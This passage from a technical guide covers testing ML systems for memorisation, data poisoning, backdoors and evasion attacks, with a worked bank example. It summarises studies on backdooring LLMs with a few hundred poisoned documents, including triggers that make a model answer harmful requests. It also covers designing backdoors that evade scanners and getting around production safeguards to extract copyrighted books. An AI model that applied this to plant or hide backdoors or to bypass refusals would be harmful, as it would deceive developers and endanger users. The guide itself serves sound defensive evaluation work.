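Training on a whole collection is much easier to detect. With 13 matched pairs, a statistical test that raises a false alarm 5% of the time would detect training on the collection 80% of the time. A publisher that suspects a developer of using its archive could use this test if it had a good comparison model and similar documents that the developer certainly didn't use. If the only comparison model were an earlier public version of the developer's model, the publisher would need 87 pairs.

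Banaei and colleagues also show why the matched documents are necessary. After training, the model assigned higher probability even to scientific papers they had never inserted, because it had trained on similar ones. This general gain was nearly twice the extra gain from inserting a paper, so an auditor who looked only for papers that had become more probable would wrongly accuse the developer of training on some of them. A developer who scores its own model can avoid this problem by setting aside random documents before training.

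### Extracting memorised text

The standard extraction test takes 100 tokens of training text, gives the model the first 50, and checks whether its most likely continuation matches the other 50 exactly. The result is yes or no, so a passage the model would reproduce in one attempt out of three can count as not extracted.

Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, calculate the probability that a model will generate a given passage. They multiply together the probabilities that the model gives to each correct token, given all the text before it, and count the passage as extracted if the product is at least 0.1%. This threshold is stricter than it sounds, because even if the model gives every correct token a 90% chance, the product for 50 tokens is only 0.5%.

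Researchers tested 14 open-weight models on 200 books, moving through each book ten characters at a time. Most of the models had memorised little or nothing of most of the books. But Llama 3.1 70B had memorised almost all of *1984* and the first Harry Potter book, and produced a nearly perfect copy of the Harry Potter book when given its first few words. An average over all 200 books would hide this, so a scorecard should also report the worst cases.

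Exact matching misses some memorised text because a single changed comma makes the match fail. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) gives an example in which a model had no chance of producing a passage exactly but an 86.3% chance of producing it with at most five small edits. The specification should state how many differences it allows.

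Commercial services add filters and train their models to refuse requests for memorised text. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tested four services in August and September 2025. In single runs, they recovered 95.8% of the first Harry Potter book from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3% from Grok 3 and 4.0% from GPT-4.1. They had to get around safeguards in Claude and GPT-4.1 but not in the other two. Across the eleven copyrighted books they tried, most experiments recovered 10% or less.

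Ahmed and colleagues warn against using these figures to rank the models, because the settings differed between them. GPT-4.1's low figure of 4.0% may also reflect its refusal to continue after the first chapter more than how much it had memorised. A developer can separate the effects of refusals and memorisation by testing the model with and without its safeguards.

A good membership result doesn't imply a good extraction result, or the reverse. Hayes and colleagues took the 1,000 texts that LiRA ranked as the likeliest members for one small model. Of these, 713 were members, but the researchers couldn't extract any of them in a realistic number of attempts. The easiest would have taken about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of success.

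Suppose the bank fine-tunes a language model on 20,000 client letters so it can draft replies. Before training, it could set aside another 2,000 letters at random and later run both tests on the two groups. The model will also complete many standard phrases in the held-out letters, and the rate at which it does so is the no-attack baseline. In a separate training run, the bank could add 300 invented letters, each with a random eight-digit account number. The chance of guessing a given number is one in 100 million, so if the model completes even one correctly, it has almost certainly memorised it.

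## Testing resistance to poisoning

When the bank adds invented letters to a training run to test for memorisation, it already carries out most of the steps of a poisoning test. For a poisoning test, it checks whether the model behaves as an attacker would want, rather than whether the planted text appears in the model's output. Attackers have three common aims, and each needs its own measurement.

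### Measuring the damage

Some attackers want to ruin the model for everyone. The tester measures this damage as the loss of accuracy relative to *clean controls*, which are models trained with the same code and settings on unaltered data. The loss means little without the *dose*, the number of poisoned records in the training data. If poisoned records replaced good ones, the tester should also train a model on only the remaining good records, because losing the others might lower accuracy by itself.

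Poisoning can do damage that accuracy doesn't measure. Wang and Luan mention attacks that degrade a model's calibration, so answers given with 90% confidence might be right much less than 90% of the time. If the bank's staff checked only low-confidence matches, they would let more mistakes through even if overall accuracy stayed the same.

Other attackers want the model to get one chosen input wrong. For example, a fraudster might want the classifier to identify one particular photograph of himself as a client. Each poisoned model either makes this mistake or doesn't, so the tester needs many trials with different targets, and usually has to train a new model for each. With a success rate *p* and *N* independent trials, the standard error is

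√(*p*(1 − *p*) / *N*)

At a success rate of 50%, the standard error is 16 percentage points for ten trials and 5 for a hundred. The ten runs in the bank's specification are therefore too few for this test. They are enough for a rough backdoor test because the tester can try thousands of photographs on each model.

A backdoor test needs to measure both the attack success rate and the accuracy on ordinary inputs. A classifier that gives the same client's name for every photograph has a perfect attack success rate, but the bank would notice within minutes. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando et al., 2025) also reports *near-trigger accuracy*, the share of inputs with a similar but incorrect trigger on which the model behaves normally. At the bank, the tester would photograph people in sunglasses that differ from the trigger. If any dark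 glasses activate the backdoor, ordinary clients will set it off by accident and the bank will probably find it sooner.

The no-attack baseline is the attack success rate on the clean controls. It may be above zero, because a classifier can learn a shortcut that nobody planted. If most of the training photographs with sunglasses show one client, a clean model may be more likely to label anyone in sunglasses as that client. The tester should exclude photographs of the target client from the count, since naming her would be correct.

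### Drawing a dose curve

The bank's specification gives the labelling contractor a single dose of 2,000 photographs and the client a single dose of 50. Testing at these doses shows management whether an attack works at the limit of what the attacker could do, but not whether a much smaller attack would also work. To find out, the tester can test lower doses too and plot the damage against the dose.

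Suppose the tester lets the contractor mislabel 20, 100, 500 and then 2,000 photographs, and the attack succeeds on average 1%, 9%, 88% and 94% of the time. The bank's original results page reported only the 94%. The full results show that mislabeling 500 photographs does almost as much damage as mislabeling 2,000, so a check that catches three in four of the 2,000 bad labels would barely help.

Each dose needs several models with different random seeds and, ideally, different selections of poisoned photographs. The tester should plot every run, because an average success rate of 50% can mean that the backdoor works half the time in every model or every time in half the models. Four doses with ten runs each would take 40 training runs, though the same clean controls can be used for all of them. To reduce the number of runs, the tester can train three models at each dose, then add more only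 where the success rate rises fastest.

The scorecard can summarize the results in one line by giving the smallest tested dose at which the attack reached a stated success rate in at least half of the runs. Management can compare that dose directly with the number of photographs one contractor handles.

### Published attacks under common conditions

An attack taken from a published paper may work much less well than the paper reports. Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2020), in *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, re-created the original tests of four attacks on image classifiers. Two were meant to change the answer on a single image, and two were backdoors. All four came from papers claiming that the attacks left the poisoned images correctly labelled and natural-looking. The researchers then ran these attacks and two newer ones on CIFAR-10 under common conditions, allowing only slight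 changes to each image and choosing the targets at random.

The table shows the percentage of attempts that succeeded. In the transfer tests, the victim trains only the last layer of an existing network on 2,500 images, 25 of them poisoned. In the from-scratch test, the victim trains a whole network on 50,000 images, 500 of them poisoned.

| Attack | Original conditions | Transfer, network known to attacker | Transfer, network unknown | From scratch |
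|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 92 | 22 | 7 | 1.3 |
| Convex polytope | 88 | 33 | 7 | 0.7 |
| Clean-label backdoor | 86 | 5 | 6.5 | 1.0 |
| Hidden-trigger backdoor | 69 | 10 | 9.5 | 2.7 |
| Bullseye polytope | Not re-created | 85 | 8.5 | 2.3 |
| Witches' Brew | Not re-created | Not tested | Not tested | 26 |

The attack may not have caused the lowest figures in the last column. A clean classifier that gets 6% of images wrong and spreads its mistakes evenly over the nine wrong classes will give the attacker's chosen answer 0.7% of the time.

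Some causes of the decline are mundane. The papers that introduced feature collision and convex polytope tested them only on networks trained with one optimiser, the algorithm that adjusts a network's parameters, and without randomly flipping and cropping the images, as most developers do. With those standard practices, feature collision's success rate fell from 92% to 51% and convex polytope's from 88% to 19%. The hidden-trigger backdoor's rate fell to 18% on ResNet-18, a more widely used network than the one in its original test. When the researchers merely mirrored the target image, feature collision succeeded 7% of the time. The original papers also used 10 to 50 trials per experiment, and some tested a single pair of classes, such as frogs and aeroplanes.

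The bank should run poisoning tests on its real training code, including the cropping and flipping, rather than on a simplified copy. The low success rates offer only limited reassurance, because these attackers could neither change labels nor make obvious changes to an image. The bank's contractor can do both, and a client can wear sunglasses in the photo booth without raising suspicion. The ranking of attacks also changed with the conditions. On TinyImageNet, which has more classes, Bullseye polytope succeeded in 44% of trials where the model was trained from scratch, compared with 2.3% on CIFAR-10.

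Schwarzschild and colleagues also tested whether a percentage is a good way to state how much of the data is poisoned. They kept the poisoned share at 1% and varied the dataset's size. The success rates followed no consistent trend, and the curves for feature collision and convex polytope crossed, so which attack looked stronger depended on the dataset's size. Two results at "1% poisoned" are therefore not comparable unless the datasets are the same size.

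Later benchmarks are broader. *BackdoorBench* (2024) provides 20 backdoor attacks and 32 defences in one code base. It reports results for 11,492 pairings of attack and defence across four models, four datasets and five poisoning ratios, which is less than a quarter of the possible combinations. A team can use these attacks if it converts the ratios into numbers of poisoned examples for its own data.

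*PoisonBench* (2024) covers *preference learning*, a stage of language model training that uses people's choices between answers. It varies model size, learning method, poison concentration and trigger. Preference data should have their own dose curve, because the amount of poison needed seems to depend on the learning method. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) cites one attack that needed around 5% mislabelled data and another, on a different preference-learning method, that did harm with 0.5%.

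### A near-constant number of documents

Percentages are even more misleading for language models, whose training sets vary widely in size. Until recently, researchers usually assumed that an attacker controls a fixed share of the training text. On that assumption, larger models are harder to poison because they train on more text, so the attacker must supply more of it to reach the same share.

Souly and colleagues, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, tested this assumption in October 2025. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch on about 20 tokens of text per parameter. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through each model's training data. They trained each combination with three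 random seeds, for a total of 72 models.

The poison was meant to make a model produce gibberish whenever a trigger phrase appeared in its input. The researchers measured this with perplexity, which is higher when text is harder to predict. They had each model continue 300 passages with and without the trigger, then compared the perplexity of the continuations. An increase above 50 meant noticeably degraded text. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked at every model size with 250, when the increase was above 200 by the end of training. The 13-billion-parameter model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this made little difference.

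The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens each, so 250 of them came to 420,000 tokens. That was 0.0035% of the training text for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the 13-billion-parameter one. If poisoning had required the same share of both models' training text, the larger model would have needed about 5,400 documents.

Suppose a scorecard tests every language model with poison making up 0.001% of its training tokens. The smallest model would receive about 71 poisoned documents, fewer than the 100 that failed to plant the backdoor, so it passes. The largest would receive about 1,550, six times the 250 needed for the attack, so it fails. A buyer would conclude that the smaller model is more robust, even though the same 250 documents would have planted the backdoor in either one. The scorecard should therefore report the number of poisoned documents and their average length,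 and include the percentage only as background.

Further experiments suggest that the pattern isn't limited to gibberish. Souly and colleagues resumed training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, from its halfway point and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. They varied the poisoned share from 0.1% to 5%, and the attack's success still depended mainly on how many poisoned samples the model had seen. They then fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-3.5 Turbo to answer harmful requests only when a trigger was present. For Llama, increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on the number of poisoned examples needed. Llama still refused harmful requests without the trigger.

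Resuming from a saved checkpoint is also useful for testing. Few developers could afford to train a large model from scratch thirty times for one line of a scorecard, but many could repeat a short stretch of training with several doses of poisoned data. They should label the result as an approximation of a full training run.

The figure of 250 documents applies to one fairly simple behaviour, producing gibberish, which Souly and colleagues chose partly because they could measure it during training. They don't know whether more complex behaviour, such as harmful actions by an AI agent in a particular situation, would need more documents. The attack also needed more poisoned samples when they packed many into each batch, the group of samples a model learns from in one step. Their largest model had 13 billion parameters, so applying the result to models with hundreds of billions is an extrapolation.

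It is also unclear how long such backdoors last. Further training on clean text gradually weakened the language-switching backdoor, at a rate that depended on how the researchers had mixed in the poison. They report that their pre-training backdoors did not survive later fine-tuning. But Yiming Zhang and others, whose work Reese and colleagues summarise, found that three of four kinds of pre-training attack measurably survived it when 0.1% of the data was poisoned. A developer should measure a backdoor after all training is complete, on the model that users would receive, because a test straight after the poisoned stage could overstate the risk.

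The bank can't assume that its image classifier follows the same rule, but it can check with little compute. The tester trains some models on all of the clean photographs plus 50 poisoned ones, and others on half of the clean photographs plus the same 50. If the backdoor works equally well in both groups, the number of poisoned photographs matters, not their percentage of the training data. If halving the clean data has the same effect as doubling the number of poisoned photographs, the percentage is the better guide.

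### Guaranteed limits on poisoned records

A dose curve covers only the attacks the tester tried. A *certified defence* guarantees that a given number of poisoned records can't change a particular answer, whatever attack the poisoner uses.

A simple way to get such a guarantee is to divide the training data into separate parts, train a model on each part, and let the models vote. The rule that assigns a record to a part must look only at that record, so that adding one record doesn't move any others. Each added record then reaches only one model and can change at most one vote. If the winning class has *n*₁ votes and the runner-up has *n*₂, the answer is safe from *m* added records as long as

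*n*₁ − *n*₂ > 2*m*

The factor of two arises because a changed vote can move from the winner to the runner-up. The tester can count the votes on held-out inputs and report *certified accuracy*, the share of inputs that the models classify correctly by a wide enough margin. This can be plotted against *m* alongside the dose curve. If the guarantee covers two records and the best attack needed 300, an ideal attacker would need more than two and at most 300.

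The guarantee reduces accuracy because each model is trained on only a fraction of the data. The bank has about fifty photographs of each client. To protect an answer from a client who adds fifty poisoned photographs, it would need at least 101 models that all give the same answer. Each model would then have, on average, half a photograph per client, which is too little to learn faces. With five models, each would have about ten photographs per client, but even a unanimous vote would withstand only two poisoned photographs. The method would work much better for a classifier trained on 200,000 X-rays to detect broken bones, since each of 101 models would still have nearly 2,000 images.

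The bank could start every model from a public face recognition network, which would need fewer photographs to learn a new face. The guarantee would then cover poison in the bank's own photographs but not in the public network's training data.

Differential privacy limits the influence of each training record, so it also limits what a few poisoned records can do. Ignoring the small allowance δ, *m* added records can multiply the probability of a bad outcome by at most *e*^(*m*ε). Suppose one in a thousand classifiers trained on clean data would mistake a certain stranger for a client. At ε = 1, five poisoned photographs could raise that to at most 15%. With seven, the calculated limit exceeds 100% and is no longer useful. The noise that provides the guarantee also lowers accuracy, as it did in the ML-Doctor test on faces.

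### Scanning a finished model

A bank that buys its classifier can scan the finished model for a backdoor, but it can't plot a dose curve or add a certified defence.

The largest public test of such scanners was TrojAI, a US intelligence research programme that began in 2020. In each round, the testers trained some models with backdoors and some without. They released a few for practice and kept the rest on a closed server run by NIST. Competing teams submitted software to estimate the probability that each hidden model had a backdoor. The rounds covered image classifiers, language models, game-playing agents and malware detectors.

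The teams mostly used two methods. *Weight analysis* looks for statistical oddities in a model's parameters without running the model. It is quick and works best on small models when the buyer has comparable clean ones for reference, but Reese and colleagues found that it works much less well on large models. *Trigger inversion* searches for an input pattern that forces the model to give a certain answer, which may be the attacker's trigger. Reese and colleagues call it arguably the most successful approach, but it takes much more computing. Covering every class in the bank's classifier would take 4,000 searches.

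In a 2024 round on language models, four teams' scanners reached an AUC of 1.0, meaning that they gave every backdoored model a higher score than every clean one. But the testers had included only backdoors that worked more than 95% of the time. When they ran the same four scanners on 12 models with less reliable backdoors, the results varied widely and the worst was roughly at chance. In an earlier round on question answering, weaker backdoors made much less difference, with a median fall in AUC of under 0.05. An attacker who can try the trigger repeatedly might accept a backdoor that works half the time, so a scanner's test results should state how reliable the backdoors were.

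False alarms were a persistent problem. Clean models learn shortcuts, such as associating cows with grass, which scanners can flag as planted triggers. The scanners also tended to overfit to the models in each round, and even a different learning rate could affect their results. Reese and colleagues list models with more than seven billion parameters among the areas the programme left largely unexplored.

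Newer scanners have made progress on language models. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), Microsoft's Trigger in the Haystack scanner detected 36 of 41 models with fixed-output backdoors and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. With so few clean models in the test, a scanner with a 20% false-alarm rate would still have about a 5% chance of flagging none of them.

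The Microsoft scanner relies on a model memorising its poisoned training examples, which may then appear in text it generates without a prompt. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tried this sampling step on a backdoor triggered by a topic and tone (an obsession with Harry Potter) instead of a fixed phrase. Only one of 512 generated texts was related to the backdoor. The paper didn't run the whole scanner, but the result suggests that a scan for fixed phrases could easily miss this kind of trigger.

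An attacker who knows how a scanner works can also design the backdoor to avoid it. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, developed a scan that reads only a model's parameters and names a likely word from the trigger. On two small language models, the scan named a correct word for all 14 ordinary backdoors, but for none of the 16 in which the attacker kept the change out of the parameters it examined. In all eight models from one version of this attack, the trigger still ranked first in at least one of the places the scan looked, so combining the evidence better might recover some of these triggers.

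These numbers determine how much a clean scan reduces the chance that a model has a backdoor. Suppose 1 in 100 models from a certain website has a backdoor. If a scanner misses 12% of backdoors, as Microsoft's did, and never flags a clean model, then a model that passes has about a 1 in 800 chance of containing one. If attackers design their backdoors to evade that scanner, the chance stays at 1 in 100.

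A positive result can be just as hard to interpret. *TokenScanner* (2026) examines small downloadable add-ons for adapting image generators. It detected 96.6% of backdoored add-ons but also flagged 11% of clean ones. If 1% of add-ons have backdoors, only about 8% of the flagged ones would contain one. TokenScanner also ranks possible trigger words, and the right word was among its top five in 99.4% of cases. Testers can try those words and see whether the output changes, which is much better evidence than a score alone. *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) similarly recommends using its scanner to decide which models need closer inspection, not to certify that a model is clean.

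Before scanning a purchased model, the bank could train a set of small classifiers of the same design, plant backdoors in half of them, and run the scanner on all of them. The scorecard could then read "No backdoor found. In tests on similar models, the scanner found 7 of 10 planted backdoors and wrongly flagged 1 of 10 clean models."

If the scan does find a backdoor, the bank may want to repair the model instead of throwing it away. TrojAI scored repairs by a measure it called fidelity:

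fidelity = (ASR before − ASR after) / ASR before × accuracy after / accuracy before

where ASR is the attack success rate. For language models, the accuracy terms came from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. The best entry on a leaderboard from late 2024 scored 0.52. Because fidelity is a product, a score near 0.5 could mean that the repair removed half of the backdoor's effect at no cost, or that it removed all of it and halved the model's accuracy. The bank should ask for the two parts separately, since the first repair would leave it with a classifier that still lets about half of the impostors through.

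## Checking that the attacks were strong enough

If a tester retries the sunglasses on the bank's repaired classifier and they no longer work, the repair may have succeeded, or the tester may have taken the photographs in bad light. A successful attack proves that the model has a weakness, at least under the conditions of the test, but any good result on a scorecard may only mean that the attack was poor.

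Zhang (2026), in *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research*, explains that a defence claim is implicitly universal, because it covers attacks that nobody has tried, while an attack claim needs only one working example. Zhang adds that researchers often test attacks under favourable conditions, so a successful attack can also mislead if a real attacker would face different conditions.

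An attack's success rate is a lower bound on what the best attacker with the same access and budget could achieve. If an inversion attack recovers 12 of 100 clients, the best attacker would recover at least 12 and possibly all 100. Only a guarantee, such as differential privacy or a certified poisoning defence, puts an upper bound on the damage. Repeating the attack doesn't help much. If it recovers none of the 100 clients, the tester can be 95% confident that this attack would work on fewer than about 3% of clients, but has learned almost nothing about how well a better attack would work.

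The best-documented cases of weak attacks come from evasion tests, in which testers slightly alter a trained model's inputs. The bank left evasion off its scorecard, but its testers could make the same mistakes.

### Gradient masking

Projected gradient descent (PGD), the most popular evasion test, changes an image step by step like the simple inversion procedure, but it does so to raise the model's loss. It chooses each change using the *gradient*, which lists how much a small change to each pixel would affect the loss. If a step moves the image further from the original than the test allows, PGD brings it back within the limit. *Robust accuracy* is the share of test images that the model still classifies correctly after the attack.

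*Gradient masking* means that the gradient gives the attacker no useful direction, even though altered images that fool the model exist. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, show how easily this can happen. A classifier gives each class a raw score *z* and converts the scores into probabilities *p*. If the correct class is *y*, the gradient of the usual loss is

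(*p*_y − 1) ∇*z*_y + Σ *p*_i ∇*z*_i

where ∇ is the gradient of a score and the sum covers the other classes. When the model is almost certain of the right answer, *p*_y is close to 1 and every other *p*_i is close to 0. The whole expression is then close to zero, and a computer may round it to exactly zero.

Suppose the scores for two classes are 2 and 1, which give probabilities of 73% and 27%. If the developers multiply both scores by 1,000, the model's answer stays the same, but the computer calculates probabilities of 100% and 0%. The model is as easy to fool as before, but PGD has no direction to follow. Croce and Hein found a published model with this problem. Dividing its scores by a constant made the same attack far more effective.

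They also propose a loss that avoids the problem:

−(*z*_y − *z*_w) / (*z*_1 − *z*_3)

Here *z*_w is the highest score of any wrong class, and *z*_1 and *z*_3 are the highest and third-highest scores overall. Multiplying every score by 1,000 multiplies both the top and bottom of the fraction by 1,000, so the loss stays the same. With a fixed step size, PGD tends to stop improving after a few steps, even if the tester allows many more. Their version, APGD, also halves its step size when progress stalls and returns to the best image so far.

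White-box inversion attacks also follow gradients, so a face classifier that masks its gradients could get a good inversion score while storing just as much information about its clients as one that doesn't.

### Re-testing published defences

Croce and Hein combined four attacks into a test called AutoAttack. Two are versions of APGD, one with the usual loss and one with the new loss. FAB looks for the smallest alteration to an image that changes the model's answer, and Square Attack tries random changes without using gradients. The settings are the same for every model. A model fails on an image if any of the four attacks fools it.

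The researchers ran AutoAttack on more than 50 models from 35 papers. Of the 49 models without a random component, 48 had lower robust accuracy than their developers had reported. The difference was more than 10 percentage points for 13 models and more than 30 points for 8. For the remaining model, the results differed by 0.03 points, and its developers had used an attack with 180 restarts that needed much more computation. In the original figures, about a quarter of the models had drops of more than 10 points, although Talluri describes such drops "in most cases".

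The table shows four of the models, which Madry, Atzmon, Pang, Xiao and their colleagues developed. Each figure is the percentage of CIFAR-10 test images the model classified correctly when the attack could change each colour value by up to about 3% of its range.

| Model | No attack | APGD, usual loss | APGD, new loss | FAB | Square Attack | All four combined | Developers' figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
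| Madry | 87.1 | 44.8 | 44.3 | 44.8 | 53.1 | 44.0 | 47.0 |
| Atzmon | 81.3 | 79.7 | 41.2 | 40.7 | 48.0 | 40.2 | 43.2 |
| Pang | 93.5 | 89.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 35.8 | 0.0 | 31.4 |
| Xiao | 79.3 | 40.0 | 32.3 | 79.3 | 20.4 | 18.5 | 52.4 |

A tester who used only the usual loss would have ranked Pang's model as the most robust of the four, but with the new loss the attack fooled it on every image. FAB failed completely against Xiao's model, while Square Attack, which doesn't use the model's parameters, did best. Three different attacks on Madry's model gave results within a point of one another, and that agreement is a better reason to trust a result than a long run of any one attack.

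The bank can combine its inversion attacks in the same way, by counting a client as exposed if any attack recovers the client's face. Two attacks that each recover 30 of 100 faces might recover 60 between them. The no-attack baseline then needs the same number of attempts, because extra attempts produce more chance matches.

### A common suite and adaptive attacks

In *RobustBench*, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) made AutoAttack the standard test for a public leaderboard, which grew to more than 120 evaluations. They excluded three kinds of model whose robustness standard attacks can't measure reliably: those with zero gradients, for example because they round their inputs; those with a random component; and those that solve an optimisation problem each time they answer. They argue that such defences, unless they come with a guarantee, often make attacks harder to run without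 making the model much harder to fool.

A bank that rounds its classifier's inputs still has to test the classifier, using an *adaptive attack*, which is designed with knowledge of the defence. The attacker can replace the rounding step with a smooth function when calculating gradients. If the defence uses randomness, the attacker can average the gradient over many runs. Croce and Hein averaged 20 gradient calculations per step when they attacked three randomised models, and found that all three were between 5.9 and 26.5 points less robust than their developers had reported.

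Adaptive attacks can also lower robust accuracy further than AutoAttack does on models that the leaderboard accepts. Xiao's model had a reported robust accuracy of 52.4%, which AutoAttack reduced to 18.5%. Croce and colleagues then ran Square Attack with 30 restarts instead of one, and it fell to 7.4%. They later added a warning to AutoAttack for cases where Square Attack lowers robust accuracy more than 0.2 points below the white-box result. White-box attackers can always ignore the model's parameters, so they should never do worse than black-box attackers.

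The bank can use the same check on its two inversion lines. If the attack through the API recovers 40 clients and the attack with the parameters recovers only 25, the white-box attack was too weak. The bank should then report at least 40 on the white-box line.

Talluri's toolkit, Auto-ART, also screens for gradient masking, but its main signal flags models whose gradients are large on average. In Croce and Hein's example, almost every gradient was zero, so this signal would miss it. The toolkit also has a version that combines three signals, including a comparison of white-box and black-box results, and flags a model if at least two trigger.

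RobustBench lists each model's AutoAttack result beside the best result from any known attack, including those that outsiders submit. A scorecard could do the same. Croce and colleagues also cite Tramèr and others, who broke several defences whose developers had already tried adaptive attacks. The bank should therefore have somebody who didn't build the defence run the attacks.

### The same attack in different software

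Programmers often rewrite attacks for public libraries without checking them against the original code, according to *Evaluating the Evaluators*. In *AttackBench*, Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024) measured how much this matters by testing 102 implementations of 20 evasion attacks, allowing each at most 2,000 forward and backward passes through the model per image. For every image, they found the smallest successful alteration that any implementation had produced. An implementation's *optimality* measures how close it came to those best results, where 100% means it matched them on every image.

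On CIFAR-10, with alterations measured by the total change across all pixels, the original APGD code scored 90.9%. The version in ART, the toolkit OWASP lists for extraction and inversion tests, scored 26%. ART's version starts from five random points by default, while the original starts from one, so ART's used up its passes before trying small alterations. More restarts usually strengthen an attack, but not when they share a fixed number of passes.

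The original code isn't always the best choice either. On ImageNet, it scored 36.2% and 39.1% under two other measures of size, while the version in the AdvLib library scored 95.9% and 97%. Cinà and colleagues note that the original used the usual loss, while AdvLib used the newer one.

They also ran each attack with no limit on how much it could change the image. A working evasion attack should then fool the model on every image, since it could replace the image entirely. One implementation fooled it on only 38%, so that implementation was clearly faulty. But ART's weak version of APGD reached 98.8%, so this check can miss an attack that works but is weak.

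Some of the other faults made programs crash, which a tester would notice. But a faulty attack that runs to the end and finds little looks the same as a working attack on a robust model. The bank's team should therefore reproduce a published result with a tool before using it on their own classifier. For extraction, they could attack a CIFAR-10 classifier with MixMatch and check that they get roughly 94% agreement from 4,000 queries, as Jagielski and colleagues did.

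### Average and worst-case results

A model that resists one type of attack may fail against another. *MultiRobustBench* (Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues, 2023) tested 16 defended CIFAR-10 classifiers against nine types of evasion attack, such as colour shifts and small distortions of shape, at 20 strengths each. Because some attacks are harder to resist than others, the researchers divided each model's accuracy under an attack by that of a reference model trained against that attack. A score of 100 means the two were equally accurate.

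The highest average score over the 180 attacks was 67.76. The highest worst-case score was 3.30, from a different model. So every model had at least one attack under which it was right no more than 3.3% of the time, while random guessing among ten classes would be right 10% of the time. The test is demanding because none of the developers had trained their models against all of these attacks, but a real attacker wouldn't stick to the ones the developers had prepared for.

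When Dai and colleagues trained one kind of model for longer, its average score generally rose, but its worst-case score fell because the model became more vulnerable to attacks that stretch and bend the image.

Talluri reports a similar gap for ten models from RobustBench, but the paper's abstract and results section disagree on its size. The abstract gives a 23.5-point gap between average and worst-case robustness. In the results section, that gap is 11.2 points, and 23.5 points is the drop from the score on the usual type of alteration to the worst score across several types. The paper is a preprint by a single author, and its percentage-point figures aren't comparable with Dai and colleagues' ratios.

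A worst-case result is only useful if the attack behind it could happen. *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models* (Silva, Maia and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool for models that work on tables, such as records of loan applications. The tool reports one result across all its attacks and another for the most effective attack on each goal. It also gives less weight to implausible altered records, since an attack might fool the model with an applicant who is both married and single.

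### Checks for each attack family

The lessons from evasion suggest four checks that a team can make before it believes a good score.

| Family | Works on an undefended model | Gets stronger with more budget | Beats the no-attack baseline | Fits the defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction | Copies an ordinary classifier about as well as published attacks do | Agreement rises with the number of queries | Does better than a model trained without any queries | If the API hides probabilities, the attack needs only labels |
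| Inversion | Recovers faces from a classifier trained without the defence | More steps or restarts recover more people | Does better than the image generator alone | If the defence weakens the gradient, the attack uses another objective |
| Membership inference | Finds members in a model that has clearly memorised its data | More shadow models help | Does better than a guess made without the model | The shadow models have the same defence as the target |
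| Poisoning | Plants a backdoor when the data filters are off | More poisoned records help | Does better than the trigger on clean controls | The poisoned records are chosen to pass the filters |

Testing the attack on an undefended model is most useful when the defended model scores very well. Suppose an inversion attack recovers 3 of 100 clients from the bank's defended classifier. If it recovers 60 from an undefended one, the defence works against at least this attack. If it recovers only 4, the attack is weak even without the defence, so the low count on the defended classifier is no evidence that the defence works.

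A budget curve that levels off is harder to interpret. The attack may have found nearly everything it can, or it may be stuck, as PGD often is with a fixed step size. To help tell which, the tester can restart the attack from other points or try a different kind of attack. If the attack does worse as the budget grows, the settings or the code may be at fault, as with ART's restarts.

Fitting the attack to the defence takes the most skill, and no toolkit can do it automatically for every new defence. In the re-tests of privacy defences, attacks and canaries matched to each defence revealed several times as much leakage as standard ones. The bank could give a specialist the full design of its defence and ten working days to attack it. It could then report the time spent with the result, because "no successful attack in ten days by one specialist" gives management much more information than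 "passed".

### Tuning to the suite

Once a suite is public, developers can run it as often as they like before anyone else tests the model. Suppose a supplier trains 20 equally robust versions of a classifier, tests them all and sells the one with the lowest attack success rate. If each result has a standard error of 3 percentage points, the chosen version's measured rate will be, on average, 5 or 6 points below its true rate by chance alone. The buyer can correct this by running the suite again with new random seeds.

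A rerun won't help if the model resists the attacks in the suite but not others. Croce and colleagues invite adaptive attacks on RobustBench partly because they expect developers to adapt new defences to AutoAttack. Attacks can also become tuned to popular models. Researchers had tried so many attacks on Madry's CIFAR-10 model that the best two differed by only 0.03 points, so a new attack's rank on that model shows little about its strength elsewhere.

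One remedy is a *held-out attack*, which the tester keeps secret until the supplier has finished the model. Suppose a new defence cuts a public attack's success rate from 60% to 10%, but the held-out attack's only from 55% to 50%. Most of the improvement is then specific to the public attack. To draw this conclusion, the tester needs to run the held-out attack on the undefended model too, because a low success rate on the defended model could also mean that the attack was weak from the start.

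A held-out attack is still a fixed attack, so it doesn't replace an adaptive one, and it can only represent methods that somebody has already thought of. Secrecy also prevents the supplier from checking the tester's code for faults like those in AttackBench. If the supplier can change the model after each result and ask for another test, it will gradually tune the model to the attack without seeing it, and the attack will no longer be held out. The bank can slow this down by returning only a pass or fail, limiting the number of retests, and replacing the attack after a few rounds.

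## Combining the results into a score

Once its attacks have passed these checks, the bank has three percentages: how often a copy agrees with the classifier, how many reconstructed faces a second classifier recognises, and how often the sunglasses attack succeeds. A plain average would mean little, because each percentage has a different no-attack baseline. To get one score, a team has to put the results on a common scale and then decide how far a good result against one attack can make up for a bad result against another.

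### Putting the results on one scale

A simple scale needs two reference points for each line. One is the no-attack baseline, and the other is the worst case, meaning the highest result that any attack could reach. The model's *resistance* is then

resistance = 1 − (result − baseline) / (worst case − baseline)

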